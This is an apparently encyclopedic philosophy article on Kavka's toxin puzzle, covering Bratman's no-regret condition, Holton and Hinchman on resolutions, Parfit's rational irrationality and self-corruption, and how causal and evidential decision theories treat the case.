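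Suppose you have decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and then find that the theatre tickets cost more than you expected, though you can still afford them. Bratman thinks it matters whether you would change your mind if you reconsidered, and whether the benefit of changing it would outweigh the trouble of reconsidering. You may have arranged the rest of your evening around the theatre, and would have to rearrange it. So it can be reasonable to stick with the theatre, even if you would choose the concert if you were deciding from scratch.

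People rarely deliberate about whether to reconsider a plan, since that would use up the time that planning is supposed to save. They rely on habits instead. According to Bratman, such a habit is reasonable if, in the long run, it does enough to help you get what you rationally want. Part of the benefit is that other people can rely on you. A friend will be more willing to arrange lunch if they know you don't cancel lightly. Bratman thinks it is reasonable to act on an intention if it was reasonable to form it and a reasonable habit then leads you not to reconsider it.

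McClennen argued that this reasoning leads to drinking the toxin. If the benefits of not reconsidering plans justify the habit, they also justify extending it to the toxin case, where it would be worth $990,000 to the woman. Nothing unexpected happens between midnight and the afternoon, and Bratman agrees that people normally should not reconsider their intentions when nothing has changed.

Bratman replies that these habits don't apply when it is obvious that you would do better to change your mind, even counting the trouble of thinking again. In that case you have to reconsider, unless you have a special reason to distrust your own judgment. It will be obvious to the woman that she should not drink, because a moment's thought will save her from an illness she considers as bad as losing $10,000, and she will have all morning to think. She knows this at midnight, so she can't expect the ordinary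 stability of her intentions to lead her to drink.

In 1987 Bratman largely assumed that any reasonable habit would include an exception for obvious cases. By 1992 he thought this might not be true, since the toxin offer seems to favour a habit without the exception. So he made the exception a limit on which cases habits can settle. A follower of McClennen can fairly ask why good consequences should justify habits up to this limit and no further. Bratman, who is worried about rule-worship, answers that a reflective person who justifies a habit by its consequences can't then ignore an overwhelming argument of the same kind against this particular act. This seems right about someone who is looking at the vial and thinking clearly, but it relies on a view about what such a person may ignore, and the usefulness of planning does not establish that view by itself.

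### The linking principle

Bratman also argues more directly against the toxin intention, using what he calls the linking principle. In the full version, which Holton quotes, the principle applies to someone who deliberates and rationally decides to do something later if certain conditions hold. If she expects to have rational control over whether she does it, she will not suppose that, under those conditions, she should rationally abandon the intention and do something else.

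The principle also covers conditional intentions. Suppose a leader thinks that if an attack came, she should abandon her intention to retaliate. Then she can't rationally settle on retaliating if attacked.

To apply the linking principle, we need to know what the woman should do in the afternoon. On the usual assumption, which Holton calls the standard view, this depends on how she will rank her options then. She will rank leaving the vial alone above drinking, so on this view she should abandon any intention to drink. She knows this at midnight, so by the principle she can't rationally settle on drinking.

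Beddor, in *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, defends a similar principle, that it is irrational to intend an act if you are in a position to know that doing it will be irrational. He uses it to solve a puzzle about knowledge. Suppose you saw your copy of Hume's *Treatise* on your desk this morning, so you know you left it there. Any evidence that you didn't must then be misleading. So it seems you could rationally resolve now to ignore a colleague if she tells you later that the book isn't there.

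Beddor answers that her report may destroy your knowledge. Suppose that knowing something requires 95% confidence, and you are 96% confident about the book. Her report could easily lower your confidence below 95%, and it would then be irrational to ignore her. You can work this out in advance, so it is irrational to intend to ignore her.

One might object that the toxin puzzle doesn't support such a strong principle, because drinking the toxin achieves nothing, whereas ignoring misleading evidence would save you from a mistake. Beddor replies with an offer in which the billionaire will pay the woman for *drinking* the toxin, but will first erase her memory of the details. Tomorrow afternoon she will find a vial on her doorstep and know only that it would make her ill. With the usual figures, drinking it would leave her $990,000 better off. Beddor thinks that she still can't rationally intend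 tonight to drink it. If he is right, she must expect to be aware of a good reason to drink when the time comes, not just expect that there will be one.

### Ann's second beer

The linking principle and the standard view together have an unwelcome result in cases of temptation. Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, quotes Bratman's main example. Ann enjoys beer with dinner and a book afterwards, but she can't concentrate on the book if she has more than one beer. Before dinner, she prefers one beer and the book to several beers and no book. After the first beer, she briefly prefers a second one to reading, though she doesn't feel compelled to drink it.

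On the standard view, Ann should have the second beer, because that is what she will prefer when she has to choose. She knows this before dinner, so by the linking principle she can't rationally plan to stop at one. The assumptions that rule out planning to drink the toxin therefore also rule out planning to resist a temptation you foresee.

Bales and Handfield (2021) think a similar conclusion about the Cookie Monster is absurd. Surely he can rationally stick to his resolution, since he made it to help him resist this very temptation.

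A sophisticated chooser accepts both assumptions and their result, so Ann will give in. The opposite response, which Holton calls strong resolution, rejects the standard view and makes the right choice depend on how Ann ranked her options when she made her resolution. Holton thinks this leaves too little room for her agency when she acts, as if she were a machine locked into its plan.

### The no-regret condition

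Bratman's solution is to ask how Ann will feel about her choice afterwards. As Holton states it, his no-regret condition has two halves:

1. If you stuck with the plan, you would be glad about it at the plan's end.
2. If you did not stick with it, you would regret this at the plan's end.

Ann meets both parts of the condition. If she stops at one beer and reads her book, she will be glad at the end of the evening that she did, and if she has a second beer, she will regret it. The woman with the vial meets neither part. Drinking the toxin will make her ill without earning her any money, so she won't be glad that she stuck with her plan, and she won't regret it if she pours the toxin away instead.

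Ann wants the second beer only briefly, and before and after she prefers the book. The preferences of the woman in the toxin puzzle never change, so she will never wish she had drunk the toxin.

The no-regret condition requires her to be glad that she carried out this plan instead of abandoning it after the money arrived. She could lie in bed with $990,000, very glad to be someone who carries out such plans, without meeting that requirement. Gauthier compares drinking with never having made the commitment, and by that comparison she has plenty to be glad about. The condition therefore doesn't refute him, since relying on it assumes that the comparison with abandoning the plan is the one that matters.

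It may also seem odd that a regret Ann doesn't yet feel should affect what it is rational for her to do now. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, explains this with a version of the case in which you have a general policy of drinking only one glass of wine at dinner. If you keep to the policy without reconsidering it, his account of good habits may explain why this is reasonable. But suppose you reconsider and find that, this time, you rank a second glass above stopping at one. Your policy still has a presumption in its favour, but your present ranking would normally override it, and ignoring that ranking would be what Bratman calls "policy worship".

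He thinks expected regret can determine whether it is rational to stick with a plan. A planning agent normally identifies with how she will see things later. If you know that you will regret the second glass and would be glad to have refused it, this can undermine your present preference for drinking it, so it may be rational to refuse.

Bratman's second argument is about which attitudes show where you really stand. Your policy organises your thoughts and actions over many evenings, while valuing a second glass "just this once" affects only tonight, so the policy has a better claim to represent you. This argument doesn't support drinking the toxin, because the woman's intention to drink is the one-off attitude and her wish to stay well is the lasting one. Bratman defended the role of regret again in *Temptation and the Agent's Standpoint* (2014).

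### Yuri's two commitments

Holton tests the no-regret condition with the case of Yuri, who loves two women, Tonia and Lara. Whichever one he is with seems to him the right one, and he promises to stay with her for good. But he keeps seeing both, and breaks so many commitments that none of the three trusts the others any more. All three can see that it would be rational for him to commit to one woman and stick to it.

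But Yuri may not meet the no-regret condition. If he is naturally contented, he won't regret abandoning his commitment, because he will be happy with whichever woman he ends up with. If he is naturally discontented, he won't be glad to have kept it, because he will have regrets either way. Or his feelings may go back and forth, so that he reliably meets neither half of the condition. If Holton is right that Yuri should persist, it can be rational to stick with a plan without meeting the condition.

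Holton thinks the condition is on the right track because regret can be a sign of a substantial mistake. This helps to explain where the condition goes wrong. Ann's regret would be good evidence of a mistake, because she would have lost an evening she wanted more than the beer. The discontented Yuri's regret is poor evidence, because he would feel it whatever he did. The woman who drinks the toxin would also have good reason for regret, since she would have made herself ill for nothing.

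### Not reopening the question

Holton has a different account of how Ann can rationally stop at one beer. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), he defines a resolution as an intention that is partly meant to defeat contrary inclinations you fear you may develop. On his account, weakness of will is unreasonably giving up a resolution because of the inclinations it was supposed to defeat. But sticking to a resolution isn't always sensible. If you resolve to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and become desperately thirsty after one day, it would be stubborn not to drink.

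To explain when keeping a resolution is rational, Holton distinguishes two versions of the linking principle:

- **Weak link:** you shouldn't form an intention if you believe that, when the time comes, you should reconsider and revise it.
- **Strong link:** you shouldn't form an intention if you believe that you should revise it *if* you reconsidered it then.

He accepts only the weak version. Suppose you are defending a ship, and your instruments show that an attack is coming from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. With more time and calculation, you could find the attacker's exact position and fire a single missile. But you expect further attacks that will need your attention, so you plan to fire a barrage across the whole arc at the best moment. If you reconsidered, you would do the calculation and change the plan. The plan is still rational because it frees you to deal with the other attacks.

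Ann's resolution can be rational in the same way. She knows that if she reconsidered after her first beer, she would decide to have another, so she should not reconsider. In *Rational Resolve* (2004), Holton adds that temptation often changes people's beliefs about what is best as well as their desires. Ann's judgment would change only if she reconsidered, so if she doesn't, she can keep her resolution without acting against her own judgment.

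Bratman and Holton therefore disagree about what it would be rational for Ann to do if she reconsiders and concludes that the second beer would be better. Bratman thinks it may still be rational for her to refuse it, because she expects to regret drinking it. Holton thinks it would be irrational to reach that conclusion and then not act on it. He points out that this need not make her resolution very fragile, because reconsidering may take some work. Ann can notice that she would like another beer without starting to deliberate about it.

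Alida Liberman doubts that this gives Ann enough protection. On Holton's account, a resolution includes a second intention, to let nothing deflect you from the first. In *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), Liberman argues that this second intention is as vulnerable to temptation as the first. If another beer looks worth having, then reconsidering your resolution so that you can have it looks worthwhile too. She suggests replacing the second intention with a desire not to reconsider. Bruxvoort replies that temptation can overwhelm this desire just as easily, and that the most rational way to resist is to develop your character so that you don't feel the temptation.

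The woman with the vial already knows that if she reconsidered in the afternoon, she would decide not to drink, and she agrees with that decision now. Unlike someone facing a temptation, she doesn't fear that her judgment will be distorted by then. The ship's defender avoids reconsidering to save time for something else, but the woman would do so only to avoid noticing what she already knows.

Holton is nevertheless more sympathetic to drinking than Bratman is. He suggests that even if people can't form the intention to drink, this doesn't show that forming it would be irrational. He considers how we would bring up children in a world with many toxin cases. We already teach children not to reopen the question of what to do once they have made a promise or knowingly led someone to rely on them. Presumably we would teach them to treat toxin offers the same way, and they would grow up rich,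 though often ill from drinking the toxin.

This shows that the training would be worthwhile. But Bratman could say that such children had acquired a very profitable habit, one that a reflective adult might not be able to justify when the time comes to drink. The comparison with promises is also imperfect, because someone who breaks a promise usually lets another person down.

### Trusting your earlier self

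Edward Hinchman agrees with Bratman that future regret helps to explain the toxin case, but thinks Bratman has identified the wrong kind of regret. In *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, Hinchman (2010) changes Kavka's story to show this. The woman now has an important lecture to give tomorrow afternoon, and has just thought of a serious objection to her argument. She needs to concentrate on the objection, and the distraction of reconsidering whether to drink would be worse for her than the illness. The toxin won't take effect until after the lecture.

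She can reasonably expect not to reconsider. She won't regret drinking, because she will have kept her mind on the lecture, but if she doesn't drink, she will regret having stopped to think about the toxin. So she seems to meet both halves of the no-regret condition. (Hinchman's version of the first half requires only that she not regret sticking with the plan, not that she be glad she did.) Yet he thinks she still can't form the intention to drink, though he once thought she could.

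To make the structure clearer, Hinchman replaces the lecture with a second billionaire, who will pay her another million dollars if she keeps her intention, without reconsidering it, until it is time to drink. Reconsidering would save her from an illness she would pay $10,000 to avoid, but it would lose her $1,000,000. He says that she now faces two toxin puzzles, one about forming the intention and one about keeping it. Both prizes are for being in a certain state of mind, and neither gives her a reason to drink.

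In the lecture version, it makes sense for her to settle the question tonight so that she doesn't have to think about it tomorrow. But as Hinchman points out, this doesn't make it reasonable to decide to drink. She could settle the question just as firmly by deciding not to drink.

| Person and plan | Free of regret if the plan is carried out? | Regret if the plan is abandoned? | Can it be a rational plan? |
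|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, stopping at one beer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The woman, drinking the toxin | No | No | No, according to Bratman |
| Contented Yuri, keeping one commitment | Yes | No | Yes, according to Holton |
| Discontented Yuri, keeping one commitment | No | Yes | Yes, according to Holton |
| The woman with a lecture, drinking the toxin | Yes | Yes | No, according to Hinchman |

Hinchman proposes that when you carry out an intention without deliberating again, you are trusting the earlier self who formed it. To form an intention, you must therefore expect not to regret that trust. He calls such regret "trust regret" and distinguishes it from regretting what you did. If Ann stops at one beer and her book turns out to be terrible, she may wish she had spent the evening differently, but she needn't regret having trusted her earlier judgment. But the woman who drinks the toxin would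 regret having let her midnight self decide for her.

Hinchman also says that expected regret counts only if it would be fair. This would help with the discontented Yuri, because if he regrets every choice, it is unfair of him to blame his earlier self for choosing as he did.

In *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, Hinchman (2017) contrasts this approach with Bratman's. Bratman first defended the no-regret condition on the ground that we have a practical need for stable intentions, and later connected it to a general account of what makes an action fully the agent's own. Hinchman wants to explain stability through self-trust. In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman (2017) adds that someone who commits herself to a plan expects her later self to be "swept along" by its part in a story.

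Bratman could reply that he never meant the no-regret condition to be sufficient, and that something else rules out the intention in the lecture case. But that other factor is probably present in Kavka's original case too, so the absence of a suitable regret would not be the full explanation. Hinchman's own account has a similar weakness. The woman would regret trusting her midnight self because she would see that she had no reason to drink. Her lack of a reason then seems to explain the regret, and perhaps also why she can't form the intention.

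### Do intentions matter this much?

Sergio Tenenbaum thinks philosophers have given intentions for the future too large a role in the theory of rationality. *Minimalism about Intention* argues that such intentions place no rational demands of their own on us. The demands come from what we judge we should do, or from what we are already doing.

Suppose you decide it would be good to go on holiday in December. Several destinations seem equally good, so you arbitrarily choose Paris, but you can't buy the non-refundable ticket until you are paid. If intentions carry their own rational requirements, those requirements should apply while you wait. For example, it might be irrational to switch to Rome without a good reason. Tenenbaum argues that there is no such requirement. He allows that people may need a general disposition not to reconsider, because their time and information are limited, but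 he doubts that even this justifies a special rule about intentions.

Tenenbaum compares intention with belief. In a difficult trial, the evidence may make it reasonable either to believe the defendant is guilty or to suspend judgment. A juror who first believes the defendant is guilty might later become more cautious and suspend judgment without having learned anything new. Tenenbaum thinks any rule forbidding this is either false or, if the evidence allows only one response, unnecessary, because the evidence would already forbid the change.

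On this view, the woman's intention at midnight doesn't affect whether she should drink in the afternoon. She has no reason to drink and a good reason not to, so we don't need the no-regret condition to explain why she shouldn't.

Ann's case is harder for Tenenbaum to explain, since before dinner she has only a plan. He holds that projects and policies are best understood as actions that extend over time. If Ann is halfway through a novel, a second beer would interfere with something she is already doing, much as making holes in a pipe interferes with using it to fill a tank. This plausibly explains why a committed reader should stop at one beer, but it works less well if tonight is the first time Ann has planned to read after dinner.

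### Rationality and success

On Bratman's view, Ann can rationally stick to her plan for the evening, but the woman in the toxin case does not get her million. Gauthier and McClennen take losses like hers as evidence that we have misunderstood rationality, and they want an account that connects it more closely with success.

Andreou (2008), in *The Newxin puzzle*, tests this approach with a new case, named after both Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle. She argues that people who revise the standard picture of rationality for this reason will have to revise it more radically than it had seemed from the debate. This is a problem for anyone who hoped that a small adjustment would be enough to win the million.

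This argument is less of a problem for Bratman because he never claimed that rational planners would win every prize. He departs from the standard view in Ann's case because she would regret giving in, whereas the woman with the vial would not regret deciding not to drink it.

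## Should you make yourself irrational to win the money?

People can gain from being irrational, or from having fewer options. The economist Thomas Schelling made this a theme of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). For example, a buyer who can prove he cannot pay more than $200,000 for a house may get it for that price from a seller who would otherwise have held out for more. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short piece about the book, Schelling lists subjects that range from wars and blackmail to the ways people discipline their children and themselves.

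Being irrational could apparently help the woman with the vial. She can't intend to drink the toxin because she is rational, and this costs her $990,000. Perhaps she should therefore make herself irrational for a day.

### A drug for dealing with robbers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a robber who breaks into a man's house and hears him calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber orders the man to open the safe where he keeps his gold. If the robber doesn't have the gold in five minutes, he will start shooting the man's children, one by one. If the man gives in, the robber may kill the whole family anyway, because they could describe his car to the police. If the man refuses, the robber may well kill a child to show that he is serious.

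The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks some before the robber can stop him. Soon he is reeling about the room, saying that he loves his children and so the robber should please kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks for more. Threats can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber can only flee. The robber also has less reason to fear that the man will note down his number plate. The man might hurt his children before the police arrive, but he has no gun, and this risk is much smaller than the one he has avoided.

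Parfit thinks that on any plausible theory it was rational for the man to take the drug. The man would also be foolish to take an antidote while the robber is in the house. But what he does under the drug's influence is irrational, so the case is one of rational irrationality. This refutes the claim that acting on a motive can't be irrational if it was rational to acquire the motive and would be irrational to get rid of it.

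Gauthier objected that the crazy behaviour is rational because it is useful in convincing the robber that threats are pointless. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) answers by changing the case so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man then has no need to act crazily, but he still burns his manuscripts, and his reason is that he wants to preserve them. Gauthier's theory at the time implied that this is rational, since it results from a disposition that benefits him. Levy also uses rational irrationality against Gauthier's view of the toxin.

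### Can a good theory recommend irrationality?

The Self-interest Theory can imply that you should make yourself irrational by its own standard, but Parfit argues that this doesn't show that the theory is mistaken. On this theory, it is rational to do whatever you expect to be best for you. Your one aim is that your life go as well as possible, and being rational is usually just a means to it. In the robbery, it is a bad means. If the man stays rational and his children die, he has gone against the theory, so the result doesn't count against it. Similarly, if you ignore a doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate and you die, your death doesn't show that the advice was wrong.

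Parfit's other example is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed, which she considers irrational because it is bad for her. But if she cared less about her books, she would find her work boring and be worse off overall. Parfit thinks she can regard her irrational acts with complacency, because they result from the motives that are best for her. A woman who had somehow made herself able to win the million could take the same attitude while ill from the toxin, without agreeing with Gauthier that drinking it was rational.

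Sometimes it is useful to change what you believe to be rational. Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One becomes someone who always carries out his threats, and forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats, which requires him to believe that ignoring them is always rational. Then the man with the bomb forgets this change and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The former slave ignores him, and they both die. Parfit says that it was rational for the slave to acquire this belief, but that this doesn't make the belief true.

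In Parfit's later version, the former slave knows that he would have died long ago if he had not learned to ignore threats, and rescuers have just landed on the beach. He has gained more from his disposition than he now stands to lose, much like the woman with the money in her account. It would still be absurd to die over a coconut because of a past benefit. Parfit admits that loyalty to a disposition that has benefited you has some appeal when the disposition is trustworthiness. But nobody is relying on the woman to drink, so she seems closer to the man with the coconut.

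### Contracts and machines

In a chapter of the 1998 essay collection for Kavka, Harman asks whether the woman will have any reason to drink. Any method of winning must either give her a reason to drink or get her to intend to drink without a reason.

The contract her son suggested would give her a reason to drink the toxin. She would gain from having fewer good options, without becoming irrational. But Kavka's rules forbid the contract, and Mele warns people who look for methods the billionaire forgot to forbid not to lose sight of the puzzle. Anyone who proposes a method that simply makes drinking worthwhile has lost sight of it.

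She could also use a machine. MacIntosh imagines a leader wearing an exoskeleton that she can't remove and that will press the retaliation button if an attack comes. Pressing the button would not be her action, so it couldn't be an irrational one. Only her decision to put on the exoskeleton has to be rational.

A machine that poured the toxin down the woman's throat would not win her the prize, because she would expect to swallow the toxin without intending to drink it. But suppose the machine acts only if she hasn't drunk the toxin herself by one o'clock. She would then be in the same position as Mele's Ted, who will drink the toxin whatever he decides and so loses nothing by intending to. Kavka's list of forbidden methods ends with "and so forth", which presumably covers this method.

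### Changing her character

Kavka says that a good person who wants to be able to retaliate must start a process, such as a programme of re-education, and hope that it changes her values. He compares her to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college, hoping to pick up the other students' habits. The student treats himself as an object for outside influences to mould.

The woman with the vial could spend time with people who always go through with dares. If she came to carry out every plan she made, however pointless, she could intend to drink the toxin. Her new character would not give her a reason to drink it, though, so Parfit would call the act irrational, like the behaviour of the man who took the drug. The rules don't mention slow changes of character, but she has only until midnight. A hypnotist might be fast enough, but the rules forbid using one. In *Just Imagine*,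 Kroon restates the rules to forbid anything that would make her irrational, which also rules out Parfit's drug.

She might instead try to convince herself that Gauthier is right and that drinking is rational. The agreement doesn't stop her from reading his papers, but her need for the money doesn't make his arguments any better. Parfit points out that a hypnotist who gave you a belief because it was useful would also have to make you forget why you had it, or you would lose the belief. Using a hypnotist this way would break the agreement's rules against both hypnosis and forgetting.

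### Changing what she wants

MacIntosh's solution is to change what you want, and it requires a specific new desire. You keep your old desires, except when you had to commit to acting against one of them to get someone else's help in satisfying it. In that case, you prefer to keep the commitment. The woman would still want to avoid illness in general, but she would want to drink this toxin. If she replaced this desire the next morning, it would go unsatisfied, so MacIntosh thinks she would have no reason to change back.

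On his view, her new desire would make drinking rational. But on the Self-interest Theory, Kate is irrational when she overworks, even though she satisfies her strongest desire, because she makes herself worse off. A day's illness might likewise be bad for the woman even if she had come to want it. So whether her new desire makes drinking rational depends on whether we judge the act by her desires or by her interests.

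A pill or a hypnotist could change your desires, though the rules forbid at least the hypnotist. MacIntosh argues that a fully rational person would need neither, because her desires would change automatically once she saw that new ones would serve the old ones better. He compares this to wanting to do something once you see that it will lead to something you want, and to revising your beliefs when you get new evidence.

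These comparisons don't help him much. If you start to want a dental appointment because it will save your teeth, you are responding to a fact about the appointment. Evidence likewise bears on whether a belief is true. The million is a benefit of *wanting* to drink, and has no bearing on whether drinking is worth wanting. If desires responded automatically to such benefits, it is unclear why beliefs would not respond to bribes. If the billionaire had offered the prize for wanting to drink rather than intending to, the woman would probably have had just as much trouble winning it.

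MacIntosh also argues that his opponents contradict themselves. Suppose the woman could pay someone to brainwash her into intending to drink. A theory on which she should do whatever best serves her desires implies that she should pay. But if the theory also forbids the intention, MacIntosh says, it implicitly forbids her to arrange to have it. Parfit would reject this last step. He thinks the man in the robbery behaves irrationally after taking the drug, but that it would also have been irrational to refuse it. Parfit accepts that the man therefore can't avoid acting irrationally, and he denies that this is an objection to a theory.

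### Imagining that she has already decided

Kroon thinks the woman can form the intention by using her imagination, and he gives the example of a bungy jump. A man who is terrified of heights stands on a bridge and imagines that he has decided to jump. He pictures himself at the edge and finds that he can't do it. Then he remembers that in the scene he is imagining, he has already decided. If he backed out, he would be like the boasters who talk about their jumps and then freeze on the platform. He keeps trying until he can live with the imagined decision, and then he decides to jump.

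The woman can reason in a similar way:

1. She supposes that she has resolved to drink.
2. She notices that after the money arrives, she won't need to drink to get it, so she seems to have a reason to abandon the resolution.
3. But she already knew this when, in her imagination, she made the resolution.
4. If she gave up the resolution because of something she had known all along, she would be fickle.
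5. She doesn't want to be like that and finds that she can live with the resolution, so she really does resolve to drink.

Kroon calls this the imaginative preconstruction of an intention. He thinks the intention gives her something new to care about, her "deliberative integrity", which she would lack if she abandoned her resolution when nothing relevant had changed. Drinking the toxin expresses this integrity, so it needn't be irrational. The rules also don't forbid her to imagine things.

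Critics may ask whether a rational person could also intend to cut off her arm for the money. Kroon replies that he claims only that being able to form the intention to drink doesn't make a person irrational, not that every rational person can form such intentions.

Whether the woman will drink the toxin depends on how much she values her integrity. If she would pay only $2,000 to avoid being fickle, then tomorrow she will compare this with the $10,000 she would pay to avoid the illness, and pour the toxin away. She can foresee this tonight, even if she vividly imagines that she has decided to drink. If she would pay $20,000 to avoid being fickle, she can expect to drink, though she would probably still refuse if the act were cutting off her arm.

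But a woman who would pay $20,000 to keep a pointless resolution sounds like someone who takes pride in keeping promises to herself. Kavka excluded people who *never* release themselves from such promises, and Kroon could say that she is less rigid. Even so, Kroon's method seems to work only if she already cares enough about her integrity, or if imagining the scene makes her care more. The bungy jump may make the method look easier than it is, because people expect to feel proud after a jump. Kroon asks us to suppose that the jumper expects no such reward, but admits that this is hard.

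### What the change would cost

A change that leads the woman to form the intention and then drink is worth $990,000 to her, so she should make it only if the expected harm from her altered disposition is less than that. Suppose a drug would make her intend to drink, but with a 10% chance that she gives away the whole prize before it wears off. The expected harm is 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000, so the drug is still worth $890,000 to her.

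A lasting change could easily be a worse bargain. Suppose she becomes someone who carries out every pointless plan and lives another 30 years. She loses overall if this costs her more than $33,000 a year. A treatment might also fail. If it has only a 10% chance of giving her the intention and harms her whether or not it works, it is worth having only if the expected harm is below $99,000.

| Method | Is drinking still irrational? | Do the rules forbid it? | Main cost besides the illness |
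|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | No | Yes | The lawyer's fee |
| Drug or hypnosis that makes her irrational | Yes | Yes | What she might do before it wears off |
| Slow change of character | Yes, according to Parfit | Not explicitly, but there is no time | Years of carrying out pointless plans |
| New desires | No, according to MacIntosh | Only if she uses something like a hypnotist | Other commitments she will now want to keep |
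| Imagination | No, according to Kroon | No | Possibly greater stubbornness in future |

The best drug would wear off before the afternoon, so that she could skip the toxin and keep the full $1,000,000. She could consistently plan this before taking the drug, because she would be planning to be irrational at midnight. But at midnight she would have to be unaware that the drug was about to wear off, or too irrational to see that she would then not drink. Parfit uses the possibility of such temporary changes to argue against Gauthier. You may benefit from being trustworthy while you negotiate an agreement, and then from losing this disposition for just long enough to break the agreement.

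### A duty to corrupt yourself

On Kavka's view, a defender in a Special Deterrent Situation ought to form the intention to retaliate but can't do so while she remains rational and good. This leads to his third paradox, which is that it can be right for a rational and good person to try to corrupt herself. Writers on strategy had discussed handing control of retaliation to vengeful people or to automatic machines. Kavka points out that a defender could also hand it to her future self, once she has made that self willing to retaliate.

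He distinguishes the risk of killing somebody by accident from the risk of later killing somebody deliberately. Someone who drives a sick person to hospital at an unsafe speed deliberately takes the first risk. A mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang takes the second, as does the defender who corrupts herself.

One might object that she would do better to bluff, since good people are hard to corrupt. Kavka answers that she can bluff while trying to corrupt herself, and that if the threatened disaster is bad enough, even a small chance of success is worth having. The paradox also applies to leaders already corrupt enough to intend to retaliate, because it may be wrong for them to reform.

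This conflicts with what Kavka calls the Virtue Preservation Principle, that it is wrong to deliberately lose or reduce one's moral virtue. He thinks we regard protecting our virtue as a special duty that includes our other duties, so we don't expect them to outweigh it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel went further and called the idea of a justified sacrifice of moral integrity incoherent. He argued that if you are justified in making the sacrifice, you preserve your integrity by making it.

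Kavka replies that this would be true if you could lose your virtue only by doing something wrong. But you can also lose it by starting a process that makes you a worse person later, and starting that process may be right. This seems a good answer. Kavka credits Donald Regan with a simpler example, in which a villain will kill many hostages unless a good man corrupts himself. The man does the right thing if he corrupts himself, even though he will be a worse person afterward.

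Kavka compares three people who might face such a choice. One refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen, which suggests he cares too much about his own purity. Another succeeds in corrupting himself, which makes us wonder how good he was to begin with. The third sincerely tries to corrupt himself but fails because his virtue is too deeply rooted. Kavka suspects we admire this last person most.

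Kroon suggests a version of the toxin offer in which the billionaire will donate millions of dollars to help eradicate a serious disease. The woman may then have a moral duty to acquire the intention, even if she has to become less rational to do it. This duty need not conflict with the Virtue Preservation Principle, because it is not a vice to be willing to drink something that harms only yourself.

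### How fragile is rationality?

In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon (1996) argued that a leader can intend to retaliate without corrupting herself or becoming irrational, though he agreed with Kavka that retaliating would be irrational. Suppose the leader imagines an attack on her country after everything she has done to prevent one. The thought makes her so angry that, in the imagined scene, she chooses revenge although she knows it would achieve nothing. She sees that this reaction is useful because her enemies can predict it, so she acquires the weapons and avoids setting up long reviews that would make them harder to use. Her enemies are deterred because they know that even a rational person might stop being rational after such an attack.

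Kroon denies that having this disposition already makes a leader less than fully rational. He compares her to Smith, who would become psychotic if her enemies did a certain thing to her. They leave her alone because they fear what she would then do, so she turns down a cure. Kroon thinks Smith is perfectly rational. A person can be rational even if she would not be under some terrible conditions, just as a glass can be fragile even if it wouldn't break under some strange ones. If the leader is attacked and retaliates, she stops being fully rational, but Kroon considers this bad luck, since another leader with exactly the same attitudes stays fully rational if nobody attacks her.

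Kroon also denies that the leader has corrupted herself, because she would still prefer not to retaliate pointlessly. But this makes it doubtful that she intends to retaliate. She seems only to expect that, in her anger, she might do something she would rather not do. Kroon's fallback is that the leader's state of mind may amount to a serious threat even if it isn't a rational intention. This could be enough to deter her enemies, who need only fear what she might do, but the billionaire pays only for an intention.

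The woman with the vial has no attack to be angry about. She can't hope to avoid the choice of whether to drink either, because she is certain to face it if she wins the money. In *Just Imagine*, Kroon therefore relies on integrity instead of anger, and he no longer treats the intended act as bound to be irrational. He admits that it is tempting to say the leader in his earlier article intends to become an irrational person rather than to retaliate.

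## What do rival decision theories recommend?

Parfit judged separately each thing the man did after taking the drug, whereas Gauthier judges an act by the way of deliberating that led to it. Decision theorists have a similar disagreement, but their rules are exact enough to calculate what the woman with the vial should do. They have argued mostly about Newcomb's problem, from which Kavka got the idea that she might look for evidence about earlier recipients.

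### Newcomb's problem and the toxin

Yudkowsky and Soares describe Newcomb's problem in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

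Evidential decision theorists choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Taking only the opaque box would mean a 99% chance of the million, an expected value of $990,000. Taking both would have an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so they take only the opaque box. Causal decision theorists choose the act whose consequences they expect to be best. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and taking both gets you $1,000 more either way, so they take both.

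The toxin case differs from Newcomb's problem in two ways. Newcomb's predictor has to forecast what the chooser will do, but the billionaire's scanner only has to detect what the woman intends at midnight. If she sincerely intends to drink and changes her mind at noon, the reading was still accurate. She can also check her bank account before she picks up the vial, whereas the chooser in Newcomb's problem has to pick boxes without knowing whether the million is there.

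In two related cases, you see the prize before you choose. In one, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large box only if she predicts that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. In the other, due to Parfit, you are dying in the desert. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy will take you to the city if you will pay her $1,000 once you get there, but she can't make you pay. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the two cases equivalent. The toxin case resembles both, because someone who can read your mind gives you something very valuable, and you can then avoid a small sacrifice without losing it.

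### After the money arrives

By the afternoon the woman can see $1,000,000 in her account. Drinking would now cause an illness and nothing else, so according to causal decision theory she should not drink. Evidential decision theory gives the same answer. Since she already has the money, learning that she drank would be worse news than learning that she didn't, because she would end up with $990,000 instead of $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares don't mention the toxin puzzle, but they reason this way about the transparent boxes and the traveller who has reached the city.

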